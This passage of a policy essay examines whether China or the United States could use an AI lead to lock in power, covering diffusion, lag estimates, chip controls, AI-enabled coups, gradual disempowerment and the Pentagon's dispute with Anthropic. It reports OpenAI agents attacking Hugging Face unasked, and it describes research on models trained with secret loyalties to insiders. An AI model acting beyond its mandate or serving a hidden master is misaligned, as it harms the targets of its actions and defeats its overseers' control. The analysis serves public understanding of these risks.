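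Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has a much more ambitious vision based on the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", which he traces to the Zhou dynasty about three thousand years ago. In his view, today's international institutions serve their member states, so nobody governs for the world as a whole. A tianxia system would make the world the political unit. It would have "no outside", meaning that there would be no foreigners to conquer or convert and no state whose interests the system could ignore. Members would try to minimise hostility to one another before maximising their own gains, and an arrangement would count as good only if it left every member better off.

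Zhao has also written about AI. In the near term he worries about job losses and autonomous weapons, but he is more afraid of a machine that can reflect on its own rules and rewrite them, because it would no longer be a tool. This fear fits his politics, because if one reckless country could build that machine, agreement among most countries is not enough, and somebody needs the authority to stop a country that refuses. Bostrom arrived at the idea of a singleton through fairly similar reasoning.

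Zhao insists that tianxia would belong to everyone and would not be a Chinese empire. The political scientist William Callahan answered in 2008 that the theory would replace the old hegemony with a new one, with Chinese tradition as the standard for what harmony requires. Zhao's reply depends on consent, but he measures consent by whether a system has won people's hearts, and he doesn't think elections measure that reliably. So nobody would have a clear right to declare that a tianxia had failed. A world with no outside would also lack the correctives that Bostrom's bad singleton lacks.

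Nothing shows that Zhao's theory guides Chinese policy, and the two conflict in one respect. Official documents consistently defend national sovereignty, whereas tianxia would put the world above the state.

### Whether China would export its system

The best-known argument that China's aims are limited comes from Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist now at Johns Hopkins University. In a 2019 Foreign Affairs essay, "A World Safe for Autocracy?", she argued that the Party wants above all to stay in power at home. It resists foreign criticism, shields friendly dictators at the UN and tries to weaken norms that would justify interference in China, all of which helps autocrats elsewhere. But it does not insist that other countries adopt one-party rule, and it works readily with elected governments. WAICO's membership is consistent with this account.

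Xi's statements can support either side. In October 2017 he told a Party congress that China's path offered a new option for countries that wanted to develop quickly while keeping their independence. That December he said China would not "export" its model or ask others to copy it. Yet the Party has since helped pay for a leadership school in Tanzania that trains members of southern Africa's long-ruling liberation parties. Supporting the school goes beyond friendly trade, although these parties were already in power and had their own reasons to stay there.

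Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes much larger aims to Beijing. In *The Long Game* (2021), based largely on Party texts, he argues that China has pursued a strategy since the end of the Cold War to displace the American-led order, first in Asia and then globally. Party leaders adopted the phrase "great changes unseen in a century" around 2017, and Doshi reads it as a sign that they had concluded the United States was in decline and that they could expand worldwide. Xi used a version of it again in his 2026 speech, but it is now a stock phrase, so the repetition adds little to Doshi's case.

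Nadège Rolland, a China specialist at the National Bureau of Asian Research, also expects China to try to reshape the international order, but she describes a loose, partial hegemony. China would have a large sphere of influence, mostly in the developing world, where governments would defer to it on matters it cared about. It would not administer these countries or convert them to its ideology.

Weiss, Rolland and Doshi differ over how much obedience Beijing would demand. Weiss and Rolland both doubt that China wants to reproduce its political system in other countries, and Doshi's claim is mainly about who leads the international order.

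This matters for step 4, which requires the leader to spread its political system or protect it abroad. On Weiss's reading, a victorious China would protect its own rule and make life easier for other autocrats, while many democracies survived. That might end liberal predominance without producing a world of one-party states. On Doshi's or Rolland's reading, China would sit at the top of a hierarchy, and authoritarian power could dominate the world even if countries such as Brazil and Senegal kept holding elections. Those elections would matter less because voters could no longer make some decisions. The claim that China could "lock in authoritarianism" could describe either outcome, but the second would require far more coercion than the first.

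*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes the fear that Chinese products will carry the Party's norms with them, a fear that depends less on grand strategy. Chinese rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and cheap Chinese models and surveillance systems are already spreading. But Drexel's own example weakens the case that norms spread automatically with products. American engineers built the internet to be open, and the Chinese government still turned it into an instrument of censorship. A determined democracy could presumably retrain an open Chinese model in the same way. Drexel draws much the same lesson, that values spread when governments work to spread them, so the question is again what Beijing would choose to do.

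### Aims before and after a decisive lead

All of this evidence comes from a period in which China has been behind in AI and has faced strong rivals. A country in that position would ask for equal access, decisions through the UN and non-interference whatever it privately wanted. Chinese officials may well mean what they say, but they have not yet had to give up much to keep these promises.

Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, points out that Taiwan is developing its own language model, using local data and traditional characters, to depend less on Chinese models. Although Beijing often praises cultural diversity, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this project. The Party applies its principle of sovereignty to states it recognises as sovereign, which do not include Taiwan.

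A decisive lead would also make it easier for China to interfere abroad. Installing a friendly government in another country now takes money and perhaps soldiers, and risks a confrontation with the United States. Weiss's evidence shows how China behaves under those constraints. If superior AI removed most of them, a mild preference for friendly autocracies might be enough to lead China to act.

The motive could weaken at the same time, however. If the Party promotes its norms because it feels insecure, it would have less reason to do so once foreign armies and sanctions could no longer threaten it. But a prosperous democracy could still threaten the Party simply by giving Chinese citizens something to compare it with. A government seeking perfect safety for its own system might therefore keep finding new things abroad that it needed to control.

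The Party has changed its aims before while staying in power. In the 1960s Mao's China armed and trained communist insurgents in Southeast Asia. By the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping had cut most of that support, because he wanted trade and good relations with the governments those insurgents were fighting. Xi turned 73 in 2026, so a successor may well decide how to use any lead China gains in the 2030s.

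American promises have the same weakness. A future president could abandon the non-interference that Aschenbrenner proposes once China had no means of objecting. Deng offered a kind of guarantee against this problem in 1974, when he told the UN that if China ever became a superpower that bullied others, the people of the world should expose it, oppose it and work with the Chinese people to overthrow it. They could not do so if China had a decisive strategic advantage.

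## The case that AI will spread and leads will be short

How China or America would use its power after winning the AI race matters only if one of them can get far ahead and stay there. Many people who study technology doubt that either can, for two reasons. First, the knowledge and equipment for building advanced AI pass quickly from one country to another, a process economists call diffusion. Second, a country's businesses and armed forces usually need many years to make good use of a new technology. If both hold for AI, a follower can get the technology before the leader has gained much from having it first.

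### Inventing first and adopting widely

Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest case about slow adoption in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it through most of its economy, usually decades after the invention. He thinks inventors get too much credit in a common explanation of how great powers rise, in which a country invents something, dominates the new industry for a while and turns the profits into power.

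Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Historians often attribute Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 to cotton mills and steam engines. He puts more weight on cheap iron and the machinery people made from it, which gradually changed many trades. France had better schools for elite scientists and engineers, but Britain had more mechanics who could install a machine in an ordinary workshop and keep it running.

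Between 1870 and 1914 Germany led the world in chemistry and dominated the market for synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the leading economic power. American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gunmaking to sewing machines and bicycles, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. From the 1960s, Japan took much of the world market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because the United States used computers across more of its economy, helped by a much larger supply of software engineers.

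Three cases are not many, and these countries differed in other ways too (Japan's growth also suffered from a financial crash). The theory is also compatible with a long lead, since some country came out ahead each time and American economic leadership has lasted more than a century. If Ding is right, a country that was much better than others at using AGI could still become the leader, whether or not it built AGI first.

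In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan did more to develop carrier warfare. Most navies were never able to adopt it. Cheap innovations that rely on commercial technology spread much faster, and their inventors gain less from being first.

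In 2018, Horowitz expected AI to spread fairly quickly if commercial companies continued to drive its development. They have, but training the best models has become so expensive that few companies can afford it. His theory therefore suggests that last year's AI will spread quickly and the newest AI more slowly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI adoption to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between better AI methods, products that use them, and the changes people must make to benefit from those products. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they had rearranged the whole factory, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American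 adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Adoption has sped up since then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which was founded only in 2021, above $65 billion, and credits coding and similar tasks for its growth. That revenue equals about 0.2 percent of the American economy, so a forecast that adoption will take decades could still be right for the economy as a whole.

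Cyberattacks are a harder case for all of these authors. Anthropic argues that a government could start using a new capability for finding software flaws within weeks. It reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If power between states comes to depend on software like this, which can be used without rebuilding factories, a lead of a few months could matter long before most businesses have adopted AI. Ding's timetable is more plausible if power depends on shipyards, drone factories and trained crews.

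### How AI crosses borders

For years, advances in AI spread mainly through publication. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could build on it. American companies have since become more secretive, but competitors can still see that a new approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and concealed most of that reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published its method. To limit the spread of ideas further, the US government would have to restrict academic research, and American companies would lose ideas and well-trained graduates. These companies also learn from Chinese papers.

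Open-weight models are harder to contain, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*). Since the leading open models are now mostly Chinese, their release mainly spreads AI from China to other countries. This does little to help China catch up, but it makes it harder for either the United States or China to decide what AI everyone else can have.

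The US government cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. It could forbid Americans to use them, but that would weaken security somewhat. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Advanced AI may spread less through Chinese models even without American action, because some Chinese companies now keep their best models to themselves.

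Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, helps China more directly. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies made a similar accusation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation. American companies can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, sharing information about suspicious accounts and hiding more of a model's reasoning. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with hidden reasoning. These measures also mean that honest customers face more checks and see less of how a model reached its answer.

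Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move, including the results of failed experiments that nobody publishes. The head of Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. Qian thinks such cases are misleading. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments.

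Washington could bar Chinese nationals from sensitive work, but researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States, so a broad ban would probably hurt the United States more than China. In an earlier case, the United States treated the rocket scientist Tsien Hsue-shen as a suspected communist for five years, then in 1955 let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

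Spies can steal AI technology that companies keep secret. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A stolen model would be useful at once, though the thief would need chips to run it and would have to steal again to keep up. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that protection against the most capable states would take years and require government help. Such protection would also involve vetting staff and separating teams, which slows research.

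Chips are the easiest of these things to control because only a few companies can make the best ones, but Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

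The Commerce Department's tighter rules that autumn seem to have had an effect. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, describes delayed releases at Zhipu and idle computing capacity in Asian data centres. So the controls can slow Chinese companies, but they also take customers away from data centres in countries whose help Washington needs. They also give Chinese companies more reason to switch suppliers, and DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

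### How far behind China is

The most careful public estimates of 2026 come from three organisations. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese models with American ones directly, covering DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI (2026) and GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

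| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open with best closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, by release date | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
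| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch combines many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older closed one. Epoch warns that both numbers may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't always release their best models.

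CAISI uses a method borrowed from school examinations, which gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. It assumes that the probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of success. CAISI then finds the abilities that best fit the results and checks when American models reached the same level.

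The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance, including some that nobody outside could have trained on, and found a lag of eight months. On a well-known set of graduate science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished programming test, the scores were 44 and 78. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would roughly reconcile Epoch's four months with CAISI's eight.

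AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it had fewer of them.

The reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how easily people misjudge the gap. The model came out on 16 July 2026 and soon ranked third on a widely used index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's supposed lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American models in cyberattack tests. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with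 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth place, behind newer American models.

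The 3 percent gap that China Daily reported in October is less impressive than it sounds. It comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared a DeepSeek score of 81.1 on a test called LiveBench with Anthropic's 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Two models that answer most questions correctly must have close scores, even if they differ greatly on harder work. Only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

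Chinese models seem to lag American ones by about six to eight months on demanding tests. The nine-month estimate in Tom's Hardware is for what might happen if distillation becomes harder, and no method is given for it. The trend since the summer has probably favoured the United States. In late November the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47 on the index that had once ranked Kimi K3 third, although changes to the index account for some of the difference.

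### Months, chips and use

All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present position. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's newest model was nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the same index. AISI likewise cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that American models made in April.

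A follower can also be only months behind with far less computing power. At the growth rates given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, larger training runs and better algorithms together produce a 13.5-fold improvement a year. If both sides have equally good methods, a leader with 16 times the follower's computing power is therefore only about 13 months ahead. A 24-month lead from computing power alone would require about 180 times the follower's.

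This arithmetic assumes that both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest training runs and that growth continues at the same rate. If growth slows, the same advantage in chips gives a longer lead.

Computing power also determines how much a country can use its AI. If two countries have equally good models but one has sixteen times as many equally powerful chips, that country can run roughly sixteen times as many copies to serve customers, look for weaknesses in foreign networks or do research. Test scores don't show this difference because they measure how well one copy does.

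For some purposes, though, a country doesn't need the best model. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A country that is seven months behind and short of chips can still do serious damage with such a model, which is one reason to doubt that a lead on tests would bring dominance.

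### Anthropic's reply and the export controls

Anthropic argues that computing power is the one input China cannot do without. Talent, data and algorithms all matter, but laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. On this view, China has stayed close only by smuggling or renting American chips and copying American models, and the gap would widen if Washington stopped both.

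Its most striking evidence is a forecast, based on the two companies' product plans, that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. The figures match a December 2025 analysis published at the Council on Foreign Relations by Chris McGuire, a former American national-security official, who argued in it for keeping the controls. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is expected to grow faster than Huawei's, not because Huawei is expected to make fewer chips.

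The figures also compare two companies, Nvidia and Huawei, while the lock-in argument is about countries. Nvidia sells chips around the world, and Chinese laboratories also use chips from Nvidia and from Chinese makers other than Huawei. The figures measure only processing performance, not memory speed. According to specifications in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's new Rubin chip does about 25 times as many calculations a second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT when running models, but reads from memory only about five times as fast. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so Huawei's disadvantage may be smaller in running models than in training them. However, Anthropic points out that China cannot yet make the fastest kind of memory in large quantities.

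For the two countries as a whole, Anthropic cites one study's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. 80,000 Hours estimates that the advantage is already sixteenfold, so the two estimates must count different things or rest on different assumptions. By the arithmetic above, an elevenfold advantage is worth about 11 months even if China could copy nothing, which is less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants.

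Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5 scored 150. So Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 in about half the time the arithmetic predicts. Copying, good engineering, or tests that overstate how capable Chinese models are could explain this. Anthropic is probably right that a shortage of chips holds China back, but the shortage has not produced an American lead of close to two years.

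People who run Chinese AI companies say that limited access to advanced chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge".

Judging the chip controls requires comparing how close China is now with how close it would be if it could buy as many chips as it liked. Today's small gap is little evidence of how those compare, though critics of the controls often cite it. The Business Times, in its report on the 3 percent figure, suggests that China's gains raise questions about whether the restrictions are useful.

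Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called US chip export controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so he is not a neutral judge. But his figure supports the more serious objection that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to improve. If those chipmakers succeed, Washington will have given up its most effective means of slowing China.

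How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. If the next two or three years are decisive, as Anthropic believes, it makes sense to hold China back now and accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If AI follows Ding's timetable, the United States might gain a few months in the 2020s and then face a much more self-sufficient rival for decades. Anthropic answers that there is little sign of China catching up in chips, which is true so far.

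### If progress becomes very fast

None of this rules out a decisive lead. A six-month lag is short at AI's present pace, but if AI research ran ten times faster, those six months would contain five years of progress at today's rate, and the follower would face weapons and defences it had never seen. Ding's history covers technologies such as the electric motor, which did not help design their own successors within weeks, so it provides little evidence about this case. It does still give reason to doubt that factories and armies could absorb new inventions that quickly.

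Fast progress might also close off some of the ways AI spreads. Chinese companies can distil a model only if its owner lets outsiders use it, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A company whose best AI worked mainly on building the next one could keep it internal and still benefit from it. Followers would then have to rely on spies, departing employees and their own research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models both a case in which diffusion closes the gap and one in which the leader's gains lead to further gains.

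But keeping the best models secret would be expensive. American companies pay for their chips partly by selling access to their models, and a company that stopped selling would have to persuade investors to cover the cost, unless a government paid instead. The expectation that leads will stay short therefore depends partly on companies continuing to sell access to their best models.

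## The case that control within the leading state matters more

Even if one country gets far ahead and stays there, step 3 of the lock-in argument still requires its political system to survive. The United States could win the contest with China but become an autocracy in the process, either suddenly through a coup or slowly as its citizens lost the means to make their government listen. People who think this is likely care less about which country leads than about who inside that country controls its AI.

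### Rulers need people who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to do work such as arresting protesters, collecting taxes and running power stations, and any of these people can refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and one commander later testified that he had disobeyed an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours, and Yoon lost his office the following April.

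Machines built to obey the president would not have moved slowly. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler no longer needs their consent. Even partial replacement would reduce the number of people whose help a usurper needs, for example if AI planned operations, ran ministries and watched officers for signs of disloyalty while human soldiers still carried the guns.

Technology has changed that number before. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give the example of bronze and iron. Bronze made excellent weapons but was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could have them, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later armed whole infantry armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. AI could have either effect. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which could spread power as iron did, but only a few companies and governments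 own the data centres needed to run millions of copies.

### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize power and end a democracy. They describe three conditions that would make this easier.

One risk is AI that obeys a particular leader whatever the law says. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would normally need generals and officials to cooperate. If AI that obeyed him had replaced many of them, he would have far fewer people to persuade.

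Another is a secret loyalty. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to appear to serve all its users while really serving that person. Governments and armies might adopt the model without knowing this, and if AI systems build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

The last is exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. This is step 1 of the lock-in argument, applied within one country. During an intelligence explosion, a company whose internal model was only a few months ahead of anything on sale could put the courts, the legislature and rival companies in the position of the follower state.

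The same mechanism applies in autocracies. In the late 1970s, senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party pushed aside Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor. A leader whose AI ran the army and the security services would have less to fear from such officials, so a Chinese victory might not preserve Party rule either.

Today's AI is neither capable nor reliable enough for any of this. A plotter needs AI that does what he wants, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did something nobody had asked for. But an attempted coup with unreliable AI could still do great damage, and companies are working hard to make their systems follow instructions.

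Davidson and his co-authors want companies to let outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties and to train AI to refuse to help with coups. They also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful systems, so that the institutions can check one another. The outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit could do some of the inspecting, provided their job includes looking for loyalties to the company's own leaders.

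### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Garfinkel (2021) notes in *Is democracy a fad?* that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Part of his explanation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from refusing it. Industrialisation reduced the first fear and increased the second. Farmers could divide up a landowner's estate, but nobody can usefully divide up a car factory, and factory owners also gain from public schools. Workers meanwhile gathered in cities, where they could organise, and governments needed them for mass armies.

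Automation would undo much of this. Workers could not stop an automated economy by striking, and a government that did not need conscripts would not have to bargain with them. The rich would also have more to fear from elections, because many people might live on welfare payments, and voters could take wealth from the owners of machines without doing much harm to production. Garfinkel thinks a major decline of democracy over the next several centuries is more likely than not.

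The long historical record is the weaker half of Garfinkel's case. Someone using the same reasoning in 1800 would have predicted that most people would always be poor farmers, since most people had been for thousands of years. His argument about incentives is better, though he admits that it ignores culture and doesn't explain many historical cases. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) has since argued similarly that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last.

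Drago and Laine look for evidence in rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource, usually oil, rather than from their people's work. Such a government earns little by building schools, because it does not need many educated citizens to pump the oil. Drago and Laine expect labour-replacing AI to create the same incentives, which they call the intelligence curse. Once companies profited from machines and states lived on taxes from those companies, neither would have an economic reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

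Oil money does not always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with resource income of a little over $8,000 a person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's sultan faced a credible threat of revolt and bought support with public services. Drago and Laine expect better surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt hopeless under advanced AI. If they are right, citizens could not count on the threat of revolt to secure such services.

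Norway did far better. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

This is only partly encouraging for democracies. Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue, but Norway still needs its nurses, engineers and soldiers. No oil state has ever been able to do without people altogether, so oil states' history doesn't show how a democracy would behave if it no longer needed people's work.

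Drago and Laine also worry that a country which taxes AI to pay everyone an income will fall behind countries that spend the money on more AI. This is a serious problem for two evenly matched rivals, but a state with a large and secure lead could afford the payments. On this one point, a bigger lead might help protect its citizens.

### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose control even though nobody seizes power and no AI rebels. Today people influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because both depend on them. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour. Consumer spending, which comes largely from wages, makes up about 70 percent of GDP.

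As AI replaces workers, less money reaches ordinary people. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that let AI decide. The more automated firms use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to automate the rest of the economy. A government that depends on taxing AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented.

People might live comfortably for a long time on investments or public payments while the economy boomed, but have less and less say in what it produced. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody yet has a plausible plan that would.

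If China led instead, its officials and companies would feel the same pressure to hand decisions to better machines. The resulting political order could be permanent without being American or Chinese in any sense that people now care about.

The obvious objection is that voters who lost their jobs would use their votes while those votes still counted. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the gradual accounts share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment and unrest could well interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to prevent this, and that attempts to protect people in one area would come under pressure from the others. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has seen a society that does not depend on human work, so there is little evidence for either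 side.

### How the contest weakens checks at home

Some measures that help a country lead in AI also weaken the people who could stop a coup. For example, vetting staff and separating teams makes it harder for foreign spies to plant a secret loyalty in a model, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice one planted by their own bosses. Secrecy can also exclude senior officials, as when Harry Truman served as vice-president for almost three months in 1945 without learning the details of the atomic bomb project. American democracy survived that secrecy, but the bomb could not do the work of officials and police, as advanced AI might.

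Aschenbrenner expects the American government to set up a centralised national project, which would pool chips and talent. It would also end the competition that now keeps any one company from having the best AI to itself for long. The Trump administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request has not yet become law, and owning data centres would give the government far less control than running the country's only AI laboratory. But a government with its own computing power would depend less on companies that might refuse it.

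Emergency powers let a president act before legislators can debate, which could be necessary if a rival were about to steal or sabotage the country's AI. But presidents can also use foreign threats as an excuse to invoke these powers. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol justified martial law partly by citing a threat from North Korean communists.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought over who may set limits on military AI. The defence department had begun using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025, and that September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account of what followed, taken from a court petition. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of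 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a national security risk to the military's supply chain under two laws.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban on the company across the government, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

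According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

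So Anthropic was able to refuse the government, and one court protected its right to criticise official policy. But the company says the refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and the Pentagon can still buy AI from a company with fewer conditions. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but also easier for a government to get round a refusal.

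The government's position has some merit too. The judges in the majority worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. An elected government also has good reason to keep a company's rules out of its weapons. A company that can make a military AI refuse orders could, in principle, make it serve the company. This is the secret loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors fear. If legislators wrote the limits into law, neither the president nor a chief executive would have to set them.

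### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June, would set some limits on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, interrupt them and take manual control. The systems would have to keep records of how they select targets, and the military could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

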